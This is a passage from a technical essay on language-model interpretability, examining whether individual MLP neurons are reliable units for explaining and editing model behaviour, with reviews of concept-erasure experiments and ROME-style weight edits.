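Reading neurons by hand is slow, so Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2, a model from 2019, based on text that activated the neuron. A language model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Of about 307,000 neurons, only about 5,200, or 1.7 percent, received an explanation that scored well. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites this result alongside earlier evidence that many neurons are polysemantic.

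A neuron can also score badly because its explanation is poor. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) split each neuron's activations into groups by meaning, had language models explain each group, and used the neuron's real activations to refine the explanations. These explanations predicted activations considerably better than a single explanation written in one pass. Many neurons with poor scores may therefore have several clear meanings, which would make them easier to understand than the 1.7 percent figure suggests but no easier to edit.

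A good score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic either. Bricken and colleagues note that Bills and colleagues scored explanations on a mixture of random text and the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. A neuron that rarely fires doesn't activate on most random text, so the test mainly checks whether the explanation distinguishes the strongest activations from zero. The test could easily miss a second meaning that activates the neuron at half strength, which is why the blinded comparison sampled from the whole range of activations.

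A neuron's weaker activations can matter more to an editor than its strong ones. Suppose that, in some collection of text, a neuron fires at strength 10 on 1,000 Korean tokens and at strength 4 on 100,000 tokens of English dialogue. Its thousand strongest examples are all Korean, so anyone reading them would call it a Korean neuron. But its activations total 10,000 on Korean and 400,000 on dialogue, so deleting it would remove 40 times as much activation from dialogue as from Korean.

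The choice of text can also mislead. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of sentences through BERT and read those that most activated one neuron (strictly, a hidden-state coordinate) in its final layer. The sentences seemed to share a clear pattern, but the pattern was illusory. The researchers found the same illusion repeatedly in BERT and traced it partly to the geometry of its activations and partly to the data, because common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English. A pattern may hold throughout one collection, or in one region of the activation space, but not in text generally. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

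The illusion was found in hidden-state coordinates, which have less reason than MLP neurons to carry a single meaning, so it is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than about the method of reading them. But interpreting an MLP neuron from its top examples in one dataset can mislead in the same way. An editor might check a neuron carefully on encyclopedia articles, then delete it and damage the model's ability to write code.

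Newer models add a complication. Many of them use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two numbers:

$$h_i = \text{Swish}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Both $g$ and $u$ depend on the input, and each can be positive or negative, so there are four sign combinations. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) collected the strongest examples for each combination separately. One neuron in the last layer of the 7-billion-weight OLMo model writes a vector that makes the word "again" more likely. When $g$ and $u$ are both negative, which happens about 17 percent of the time, the neuron's strongest examples are places where "again" is a plausible next word, such as after "once". When both are positive, the strongest examples have no obvious pattern.

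Swish never falls below about −0.28, so a negative $g$ keeps the product small, however meaningful it is. A list of the neuron's largest activations would therefore miss its clearest role, which occurs when $g$ is negative. In 68 percent of cases, $g$ is positive and $u$ is negative, so the activation is negative and makes "again" less likely. The strongest of these cases come just before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". Deleting this neuron would presumably make "again" less likely in some places and more likely in others.

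### A few hundred neurons that control a behaviour

Neurons may still be useful units for studying a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of neurons can control a behaviour. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 neurons (32 layers of 14,336).

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". The researchers used four types of sentence, some with distracting nouns between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each type, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the important neurons, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs. They measured the behaviour by $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

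To choose neurons, they gave each one an attribution score, an estimate of how much it contributes to $m$:

$$\text{score} = \bigl(v(x) - v(x')\bigr) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation on a sentence, $v(x')$ is its activation on the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and the derivative estimates how much $m$ changes with the neuron's activation. An ordinary derivative can be unreliable in a deep network, so the researchers used RelP, which takes the derivative in a simplified version of the model. RelP freezes parts of each non-linear step at their values for that sentence, so that attention, for example, moves information in a fixed pattern. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, so a plain derivative would count its contribution twice, and RelP halves that contribution to correct for this. The researchers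 used the original model to test the neurons they selected.

The selected neurons form a circuit, the part of the network that supposedly produces the behaviour. One test keeps the circuit and sets every other neuron to its average over the dataset:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

In this formula, $m_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model and $m_{\text{none}}$ from a model with all its neurons set to their averages. A perfect circuit scores 1. The opposite test, completeness, sets the circuit's neurons to their averages and leaves the others unchanged. A perfect score on this test is 0, because the behaviour should disappear.

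Arora and colleagues got nearly perfect scores on both tests with about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000. Their count treats the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. Completeness tests coverage, one of the criteria for judging an edit, and these neurons pass. By contrast, zeroing the neurons that Dai and colleagues found for each fact in BERT left most of the right answer's probability intact.

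They made the same measurements with features from existing sparse autoencoders, which needed circuits of about the same size. Earlier comparisons had favoured learned features, and the researchers suggest two reasons. First, those comparisons often used the MLP's output vector, which has no privileged basis, instead of its neurons' activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, most earlier work used integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the derivative over several steps between two inputs and is noisy in deep models. With that method, neurons still did slightly worse than the learned features, but with RelP they did about as well.

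Neurons also have an advantage over learned features because they are actual parts of the network. An autoencoder leaves some of the activation unexplained, and it can split one feature into several or merge several into one. Results on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, were similar. The researchers suggest that gated neurons may let newer models store more features without each behaviour needing more neurons. If so, the low scores from the 512-neuron model may be weak evidence about current models.

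A second experiment used the instruction-following version of Llama and 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, the researchers used RelP to find 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

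Changing only neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. This is about as strong as the case for editing a single neuron gets. The group experiment is a somewhat weaker test of predictability because the researchers selected neurons with suitable descriptions and chose each group's multiplier from a range between −4 and 4.

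### What the same neurons do on other inputs

These findings are compatible with widespread polysemanticity, because the attribution score measures only what a neuron does within the task. Suppose a neuron fires for plural subjects and also for Korean. Both sentences of every pair in the agreement test are in English, so the neuron's response to Korean adds nothing to $v(x) - v(x')$. The neuron gets a high score for its response to plurals, and would get the same score if it also responded to a dozen other things that don't appear in the test.

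The faithfulness test also narrows the question, because it sets the other neurons to their averages over the task's own sentences. Those averages preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as being short and in English. The 200 neurons supply the part of the computation that varies with whether the subject is singular or plural, and thousands of others may supply the part that stays the same.

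The paper's further experiments include a neuron that contributes to two different tasks. In one experiment, Llama added pairs of numbers below 100, and the researchers listed neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. In another, it gave the opposites of words such as "hot" and "big" in nine languages, and they listed neurons whose contribution depended on the language. Neuron 936 in layer 30 is on both lists. Its contribution differs between sums ending in 1 and other sums, and between questions in English and questions in other languages. It contributes only about one percent in either case, so deleting it alone would probably do little. But an editor who deleted every neuron on the arithmetic list would also delete this one, and might not check whether the model's English had changed.

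Each possible last digit of the sum had at least one neuron that strongly indicated it. One neuron contributes when the answer ends in 7. Its automatic description, based on ordinary text, mentions years ending in 7 in passages about American presidents and history. Another contributes when the answer ends in 1, and its description mentions the word "and" before lists. The years and the sums may share a feature, perhaps just that the next digit is 7, in which case the first neuron is broader than the task suggests but not polysemantic. The connection between "and" and sums ending in 1 is harder to see. Arora and colleagues observe that these descriptions generally do not indicate the neurons' role in addition. Examining a neuron only on ordinary text, or only on one task, can therefore miss part of what it does.

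A rough calculation of our own shows how each behaviour can depend on few neurons even if almost every neuron contributes to several behaviours. Suppose that Llama has 10,000 distinct behaviours and that each depends on 200 neurons chosen at random. That makes two million pairings of a behaviour with a neuron, spread over about 459,000 neurons, so the average neuron contributes to more than four behaviours. Real circuits aren't random. Agreement in English and agreement in German might share neurons for reasons other than chance, and some neurons contribute to nearly every behaviour. In the questions about capitals and the later experiments, the researchers removed 12 neurons from the circuits by hand because these neurons were always active and appeared in every dataset.

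A permanent edit to a neuron affects everything the neuron responds to, because the edit applies to every token of every later text. People can ignore a neuron's other responses if they only want to understand one answer, or to steer the model by changing its activations for a single question. Deleting neuron $i$ removes the vector $h_i w_i$ wherever the neuron fires. The direction $w_i$ is the same everywhere, so the edit removes the same kind of output from a Korean recipe as from the sentence about the secretaries. Editing 200 neurons to change how a model handles plurals could cause 200 sets of such side effects, and neither faithfulness nor completeness would reveal them.

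Neuron 8079 may be an exception. It is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and if that is all it responds to, deleting it would be a fairly specific edit. But a language model proposed 20 descriptions, and this one was chosen because it best predicted the neuron's activations, so it could have missed weaker or rarer uses. Deleting the neuron and measuring the model's loss on many other kinds of text would test this. Changing the neuron only when a question is about state capitals would avoid most side effects, but the editor would need a reliable way to recognise such questions, and the neuron alone would no longer be the unit of the edit.

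## Erasing a concept by switching neurons off

Switching a neuron off and testing the model on other tasks can show what else the neuron does. Several groups have tried to remove a concept or an unwanted behavior from a language model by switching off anywhere from a few neurons to nearly a thousand. Some of these edits damaged much more than their target, and at least one was a useful repair.

### Zeroing the most active units

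Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tried to erase news topics from Llama-3.2-3B. They used AG-News, a collection of short news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The model read a few labelled examples in its prompt and named the topic of a new item. The researchers kept only items that the model labelled correctly, so its accuracy before any edit was 100 percent.

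To erase sports, for example, they recorded one late layer's activations on sports items and ranked its units by average absolute value. They then set the top 30 percent of units to zero and had the model label the items again. A perfect edit would make the model mislabel every sports item and change none of its other answers. They also measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

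Averaged over the four topics, accuracy on the target topic fell by 93 points, so coverage was good. But accuracy on the other three topics fell by 66 points, to 34 percent, about what the model would get by picking one of three topics at random. Perplexity rose from 7.0 to 12.8. The MMLU score fell only from 53 to 51 percent, so the edit would have looked nearly harmless on that test alone.

Erasing world news lowered scores on the other topics by an average of 53 points, and erasing business lowered them by 80. Part of the loss from erasing business might reflect real dependence between topics, since business and technology stories have a lot in common (one item in the collection is about Oracle's database sales). It is hard to tell because the published averages combine the three other topics.

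Some of the trouble comes from the ranking, because a unit with a large value on every kind of text ranks high for every topic, and zeroing it hurts performance on all of them. In GPT-2, Haider and colleagues compared the top 30 percent of units for positive film reviews with the top 30 percent for negative ones. The two lists overlapped by more than 60 percent, while two random selections would be expected to overlap by 30 percent. They count the shared units as polysemantic, but a unit can be on both lists without distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones.

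Two other ways of ranking units were no more selective in Llama when tested on short texts labelled with emotions, again with 30 percent of the units zeroed. The first ranked units by their weights in a linear classifier trained to recognise the emotions, and accuracy fell by 18 points on the target emotion and 17 on the others. The second ranked units by how much their average value differs between emotions, and accuracy fell by 75 points on both the target and the others.

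### Zeroing a unit only within a range

Haider and colleagues noticed that a unit's values on items about one topic roughly follow a bell curve, and that the curves for different topics often have different centres. In Llama's unit 1525, items near the centre of the technology curve are about microprocessors, while items near its upper edge tend to be more about business. One of these is a story about subscription prices for Wi-Fi.

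They therefore tried zeroing a unit only when its value $h_i$ lies close to the target topic's average:

$$\mu - 2.5\,\sigma \;\le\; h_i \;\le\; \mu + 2.5\,\sigma$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the unit's mean and standard deviation on the target topic. If the target's values follow a bell curve exactly, almost 99 percent of them lie in this range, so the edit still affects nearly every item on the topic. It leaves values outside the range unchanged.

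The table compares the two methods on AG-News and on DBPedia-14, a dataset of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 categories. Accuracy changes are in percentage points. Before the edits, Llama's perplexity was 7.0 and its MMLU score was 53 percent.

| Dataset | What the edit zeroes | Target class | Other classes | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | All values of the chosen units | −93 | −66 | 12.8 | 51.0 |
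| AG-News | Only values in the range | −94 | −48 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| DBPedia-14 | All values of the chosen units | −99 | −91 | 12.2 | 50.7 |
| DBPedia-14 | Only values in the range | −99 | −66 | 7.9 | 53.5 |

Range masking erases the target just as thoroughly and avoids most of the rise in perplexity, but it still severely reduces accuracy on the other classes. On AG-News, the edited model gets only about half of the items on other topics right.

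Suppose that another topic's values have the same spread as the target's and that the two averages are two standard deviations apart, which is a fairly clear separation. The edit still zeroes 69 percent of the other topic's values, because they fall inside the target's range. At three standard deviations it zeroes 31 percent, and the ranges stop overlapping only at about five. In real units, topics are often much less separated than that. Haider and colleagues measured the overlap between pairs of AG-News topics in Llama and found that it was below 25 percent in 18 percent of cases and above 75 percent in 28 percent.

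The researchers did less harm with a gentler edit, which multiplied each value in the range by a factor that is zero at $\mu$ and rises to one half at the edges, instead of zeroing them all. This suppresses the values most typical of the target and preserves more of those that could belong to something else. Over the 14 DBPedia categories, other classes lost about 19 points on average instead of 66. But the target lost only 69 points on average, and less than 25 for some categories, so part of the improvement came from erasing less.

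Range masking also worked much better for narrower concepts. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop Llama from predicting particular words and punctuation marks, this time choosing 20 percent of the units. When the target was the question mark, range masking lowered accuracy on it by 89 points and on full stops and exclamation marks by 9. Full masking lowered accuracy on those other marks by 23 points. For "they", full masking lowered accuracy by 50 points on the target and 40 on the other pronouns, while range masking lowered it by 61 and 9.

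The older models gave different results. Haider and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to output the class labels and zeroed half of the units. Range masking cut accuracy on the target topic in AG-News by 85 points and on the others by only 6. But when the target was science and technology, the other topics lost 8 points, compared with 2 under full masking, and the model's average confidence in the right answer for them dropped by 51 points instead of 4. Fine-tuned BERT had the opposite problem to Llama, in that neither method harmed the other topics but the target lost only about 27 points.

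Range masking depends on a unit's current value, so it no longer edits the whole unit. In effect, it uses each unit's value separately to judge whether the text is about the target, and a single unit's value is a poor indicator of that. The values of all the units together would be a far better indicator, since the unedited model can name the topic. But an editor who used them together would have built a topic detector, and single units would no longer determine where the edit applies.

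### Were these units neurons?

The units in these experiments are coordinates of the hidden state, the vector passed between layers, rather than MLP neurons. That vector has no privileged basis, so we would expect its coordinates to be poor units for editing. Their failure doesn't prove that MLP neurons would do as badly.

A second reason for caution is that the edit is large. Llama-3.2-3B passes 3,072 numbers between layers, so masking 30 percent of them zeroes about 920, and the ranking picks the largest. The next step in the network rescales its input to a standard size, which enlarges whatever is left. Zeroing 920 coordinates would probably hurt the model whichever ones were chosen. The main results include no comparison with randomly chosen coordinates, so we can't tell how much of the damage comes from sharing. In GPT-2, performance collapses suddenly once full masking covers more than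 half of the coordinates, but it declines gradually under range masking, even when all of them are masked.

The damage to other emotions also depends on the layer. Haider and colleagues repeated the emotion experiment in each of GPT-2's 12 layers, zeroing 20 percent of the coordinates. In layer 3, the other emotions lost more than 80 points whichever emotion was the target. In layer 12, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, they lost 6 points on average. So the fairly specific results in GPT-2 depend on editing just before the output.

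Editing a direction instead of individual coordinates doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. Haider and colleagues tried this in a middle layer of Llama, using the difference between the average activation on the target class and the average on the others. Removing that direction erased the other classes along with the target and raised perplexity sharply. Subtracting twice the difference from the activations worked better. For one class this barely affected the target, but for the others the results were comparable to range masking, though perplexity rose much more. In another model, Gemma-2-2B, they found that switching off sparse-autoencoder features also harmed other classes, though less when they masked only a range of each feature's values.

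### Removing one meaning of a word

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, edited real MLP neurons, and far fewer of them. They wanted to disturb GPT-2's handling of one sense of a word, such as "bank" meaning a lender, without disturbing the other, such as the side of a river. They scored each neuron by how differently it responds to the two senses:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

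Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the neuron's average activations on sentences with sense A and sense B, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of its activations within one sense. Neurons that score above 2, fewer than one percent of the total, are sense-selective. Neurons that score below 0.5 and have above-median activation are sense-blind.

For each of 53 words, the researchers replaced the activations of 142 neurons at the word's position with their averages. They did this for neurons selective for each sense of the word, for sense-blind neurons and for random neurons, and measured how perplexity changed on sentences with each sense.

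| Neurons replaced | Sense A sentences | Sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons selective for sense B has a clear and specific effect. The result for sense A is less convincing, because replacing random neurons lowered perplexity on sentences using sense A by 0.64, a larger change than the 0.55 from replacing the selective ones. The advantage of selective neurons also shrinks in larger models. Replacing them changed predictions three to five times as much as replacing the other groups in models of up to 345 million weights, but 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 or 13 billion.

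The edit applied only where the word "bank" occurs, so the experiment shows that some neurons separate two senses of the word, but not what those neurons do in the rest of the text. Deleting them permanently could have side effects that this experiment could not detect.

Ait Hou and Hwa mainly warn about how researchers count polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides may be responding only to the word "bank" rather than combining two unrelated concepts. Across nine models and 407 ambiguous words, two sentences using the same word in different senses activated more neurons in common than two sentences with synonyms. About 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word form, but the data consisted of sentences with ambiguous words, so the share in ordinary text could be quite different.

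Ambiguous words explain only a small part of the problem. Correcting a standard polysemanticity score for them reduced the number of flagged neurons in GPT-2 by between 6.5 and 10.4 percent. The researchers consider this figure conservative, so the true share may be higher, but ambiguity can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests. A neuron for the word "bank" is still the wrong unit for an editor who wants to remove only the financial meaning, though its side effects are easier to foresee because the editor can look up the word's other meanings in a dictionary.

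### Neurons with hundreds of meanings, and neurons for one fact

Side effects are harder to predict for neurons that serve many features. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, studied such neurons in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-70M. They took features from sparse autoencoders, grouped those with similar meanings, and counted how many groups each neuron was strongly connected to. Then they switched neurons off or amplified them, and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved towards the meanings of the connected features.

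Neurons with more connections generally moved the predictions further, except for a few with more than 500 connections. Switching these off had less effect than switching off less polysemantic neurons, but amplifying them had a far larger effect. Gong and colleagues don't establish why. Perhaps other neurons can make up for a missing contribution but can't cancel an excessive one. An editor who finds that a neuron can be switched off harmlessly can't conclude that it is safe to amplify.

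Dai and colleagues edited far fewer units, about four "knowledge neurons" per fact. Some of their edits were much more specific than masking 920 coordinates in Llama, but zeroing a fact's neurons left most of the correct answer's probability in place. The models and tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but in both cases the edit gained either effectiveness or specificity by giving up some of the other.

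It is also doubtful that these neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues kept neurons that recurred across different wordings of a fact, but all those wordings have the same answer. A neuron that makes "Dublin" more likely in texts about Ireland would therefore be kept too. Deleting it would make the model less likely to answer "Dublin" when asked for the capital of Ireland, but also when asked where James Joyce was born.

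Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They applied the same kind of search and edit to grammar, such as the agreement between "these" and a plural noun, and found neurons for it too. Agreement is not a fact about the world, so finding neurons whose removal lowers an answer's probability is not enough to show that they hold knowledge. Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers store patterns of language, and that an account of how models recall facts has to include other parts of the network, such as attention. They object to the name "knowledge neuron" more than to the measurements, since the neurons do affect the answers. But someone who edits these neurons believing that they contain one fact will look for side effects in the wrong places.

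### Stopping a model from slipping into English

The most successful of these edits was to Llama3-8B, which often replies in English to a question in another language. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested the model in 14 languages other than English and found that only 36 percent of the lines it wrote were in the right language. Zeroing 100 MLP neurons, fewer than one in 4,500, raised the share to 78 percent.

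To find the neurons, they looked at the position where a reply switches to the wrong language. They gave each neuron a score for how much it pushes the model towards the first wrong token, $t$:

$$\text{score} = \log p(t \mid r + v) - \log p(t \mid r)$$

Here $v$ is the vector the neuron adds to the vector $r$, which includes the output of the attention block. Both probabilities come from converting a vector directly into a prediction, as if the model ended there. High-scoring neurons were concentrated in the last layers.

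Nie and colleagues then compared three ways to choose 100 neurons:

- Choosing the neurons that were most often among the 300 highest-scoring had no effect, with 36 percent of lines in the right language.
- Choosing those with the highest total score raised the share to 67 percent.
- Choosing those whose score dropped most in a second model gave the 78 percent. This was a version of Llama3-8B with extra training on conversations in many languages, which has almost no language confusion.

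All three edits zeroed the same number of neurons, so their results differed only because of which neurons they zeroed. Many neurons that matter at the switch presumably matter nearly everywhere, for instance because they help form any grammatical sentence. Comparing the two models filters these neurons out, because the extra training left their importance largely unchanged.

The researchers chose neurons using prompts from one source and tested the edit on prompts from another, where the share of correct lines rose from 40 to 74 percent. The edit had not made the model's replies garbled: they were slightly more predictable to a separate language model than before, with perplexity falling from 25.8 to 21.8. Accuracy at judging whether a review was positive stayed at about 98 percent.

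On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell only from 46.4 to 44.9 percent, but some languages changed much more. Accuracy in Vietnamese fell from 46 to 37 percent and in Russian from 37 to 30, while in Turkish it rose from 46 to 52. Some of these changes may be noise, since XNLI has three possible answers and the model was not far above chance before the edit. They are still too large to support the claim that the edit leaves general ability intact in every language.

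The repair was also less complete than the paper suggests. Nie and colleagues say it matches the extra multilingual training for most languages. The retrained model writes about 98 percent of its lines in the right language, but the edited model comes within ten points of the retrained one in only four of the 14 languages: Portuguese, Chinese, Spanish and Italian. In Korean, the edited model still writes only 40 percent of its lines in the right language.

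Even so, this worked much better than erasing news topics, probably partly because a reply in the wrong language can result from a single token. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues left the neurons alone and replaced only the first wrong token with the one that the retrained model would have written. Over 15 languages, including English, this raised the share of correct lines from 40 to 73 percent. The unedited model can evidently write the other languages once it has started, so the neuron edit only had to switch it from one language it could already write to another. Erasing a topic is harder, because the editor has to remove every route by which the model could recognise it.

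The neurons' location would also have helped. In the last layers, a neuron's output goes through little further processing before it affects the next token, so its score should predict the effect of deleting it fairly well. An early neuron feeds many later computations, so a score that leaves them out would be less reliable.

This method only works for behaviours that a second model already gets right, and an owner who has such a model could often just use it. Nie and colleagues reply that the retrained model picked up faults from its training data, such as stray HTML tags, that the edited model doesn't have. They selected neurons separately for each language, so an owner with users in several languages would have to switch between edits or combine them, and the paper doesn't test a combination.

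The most obvious possible side effect is on the model's English. Most of the wrong tokens were English, so the search picked out neurons that make English words more likely. Deleting them could make the model worse at English or cause it to slip into another language when the user wants English, but no test of the edited model was in English.

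## Changing one fact or behaviour by changing weights

Switching off a neuron removes its entire output. Changing weights looks more precise, because an editor can alter a layer's output for one pattern of activations and keep most of its output for others. How precise the edit can be depends on how much the patterns overlap.

### What a training step changes

The usual way to change a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the new behaviour. Let $f(x)$ be a number that measures the behaviour on input $x$, such as the log-probability of the desired answer. To raise it, a training step moves each weight in proportion to how strongly $f(x)$ depends on that weight:

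$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\eta$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ lists the derivative of $f(x)$ with respect to every weight. If the step is small, it changes the same measure on another input $x'$ by

$$\Delta f(x') \approx \eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

If this dot product of the two gradients is zero, the step does not change the other behaviour, to first order. Dividing the dot product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the gradient similarity, which helps predict where an edit will spread.

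Now suppose that training changes only $W_{\text{out}}$, the second matrix of one MLP layer, written $W$ from here on. Let $k$ be the layer's neuron activations on input $x$, and let $g$ list how strongly $f(x)$ depends on each entry of the layer's output. The overlap then splits into two factors:

$$\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x') = (g\cdot g')\,(k\cdot k')$$

The step moves the layer's output on $x'$ by $\eta\,(k\cdot k')\,g$, which is zero only if the two inputs to the layer, $k$ and $k'$, are perpendicular. If they aren't, the behaviour on $x'$ stays the same only if it doesn't depend on the direction $g$.

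The invented layer with two neurons represents Korean text as (1, 0), recipes as (0, 1) and legal prose as (0.7, 0.7). A training step on Korean text leaves the output for recipes unchanged, but it shifts the output for legal prose by 0.7 times as much as it shifts the output for Korean.

Two inputs rarely produce perpendicular activation vectors in a ReLU layer. The activations are never negative, so the products summed in $k\cdot k'$ can't cancel, and a single neuron that fires for both inputs makes the sum positive. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, two unrelated inputs that each activate 10 percent of a layer's neurons would share about 41 active neurons by chance.

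Confining an edit to one weight, even a well-chosen one, can make its side effects on other inputs more harmful. Suppose, as our own illustration, that every input activates 100 neurons at strength 1, and that any other input shares ten of them at random. Spreading the edit evenly over the 100 neurons' weights shifts the output for every other input by a tenth of the intended amount. Making the whole edit through one neuron's weight shifts the output for a tenth of the other inputs by the full amount and doesn't affect the rest. The average side effect is the same, but later layers can often tolerate a small disturbance, while a full-sized one is likely to change the answer.

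### Writing one fact into a layer

The best-known weight edits calculate the change directly instead of finding it by training. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the weight matrix $W$ as a store of facts. A subject such as the Eiffel Tower produces a pattern of neuron activations, called the key $k$, and the layer's output is the value $v = Wk$.

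To make a model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, ROME first computes a key, $k_e$, by putting various random texts in front of the subject and averaging the activations at the subject's last token. It then uses gradient descent to search for a value, $v_e$, a vector that makes the model give the new answer when substituted for the layer's output (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, 2024).

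What remains is to find a new matrix $W'$ that satisfies $W'k_e = v_e$ and disturbs the stored facts as little as possible. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values as the columns of $V$. If the original $W$ fits these pairs as well as any matrix can (in the sense of least squares), it satisfies

$$W K K^T = V K^T$$

Adding the condition for the new fact introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$:

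$$W' K K^T = V K^T + \Lambda k_e^T$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^T$, gives the edit:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_e)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_e - W k_e}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

The matrix $C$ records which directions the stored keys use most, and in practice editors estimate it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ steers the edit away from those directions. The change has rank one because it is one column times one row, but it can alter every number in the weight matrix. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion weights, editing one fact can therefore change about 67 million numbers. ROME's unit of editing is a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons and weights.

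A later method, MEMIT, inserts many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It balances fitting the new facts against preserving old ones, rather than requiring an exact fit to each new fact.

Meng and colleagues present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge and do not recommend it for large-scale use. They also note that its edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Even this more flexible unit fails the test of coverage if the editor counts both sentences as one fact.

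### The interference formula

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what a sequence of such edits does to an unrelated fact. Multiplying the change in $W$ by an old key $k_j$ gives the shift in that key's value. After $n$ edits, the total shift is

$$\Delta_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_{e_i}, k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_e, k_j) = \frac{k_e^T C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^T C^{-1} k_e}$$

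where $\delta_i$ is the change in value that edit $i$ was meant to make. The coefficient $p$ is the share of an edit that leaks to another key. It is 1 if the two keys are the same, and 0 if they are perpendicular after the whitening transformation, which multiplies each key by $C^{-1/2}$ to even out the directions that stored keys use most. If $p$ were zero for every pair of facts, one could edit forever without any damage.

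The following arithmetic is our own. Suppose $p = 0.1$ between an unrelated fact and every edited fact, and all the edits are the same size. One edit then shifts the unrelated value by a tenth of the intended change. A hundred edits shift it by ten times the intended change if all the shifts have the same sign. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel, and the total is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ times the intended change.

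Hu and colleagues say that interference accumulates linearly, but this is only true if the shifts line up. After 10,000 edits, the total would be 1,000 times the intended change if the shifts line up and ten times if their directions are random.

They measured $p$ in every layer for every pair among 128 facts that all the tested models could recall. The eleven models had between about 100 million and 13 billion weights and came from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Every layer of every model had pairs with non-zero $p$. Most values clustered around zero, but a few were much larger. Positive and negative values would partly cancel over many edits to unrelated subjects, so the random case is probably the better guide.

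In the three model families where Hu and colleagues compared several sizes, larger models tended to have more of their values close to zero. They measured this by kurtosis, which is high when most values crowd around the middle and a few lie far out. Kurtosis was generally higher in early layers than in late ones. It was also lower in Llama 2 than in smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so size helps but isn't the only factor.

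Whitening partly explains why the overlaps between keys cluster around zero, because it shrinks directions that many keys share. Without whitening, the angles between keys in the two Llama 3 models did not tend towards 90°. The effect of an ordinary training step on other facts depends on the unwhitened dot product between keys, so fine-tuning on one fact should disturb others more than a ROME edit of the same size.

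The largest overlaps are also less informative than they seem. In GPT-J's first layer, the overlap $p$ is 1.00 between "Vladimir Mayakovsky" and "Vladimir Bukovsky", and between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues suggest that the model treats closely related knowledge alike, and expect that an edit changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's.

We think the spelling of the names is a more likely explanation. The keys come from the last token of each subject, and the MLP in GPT-J's first layer receives information about that token alone, because attention in that layer runs alongside the MLP instead of before it. Any two subjects that end in the same token therefore have the same key in that layer, and both operating systems end in "1". This would also explain why the list of the strongest overlaps there drops directly from 1.00 to 0.13. An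 edit in that layer would affect every subject with the same last token. This is a clear case of subjects sharing weights, but it is weak evidence about how the model stores knowledge. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6.

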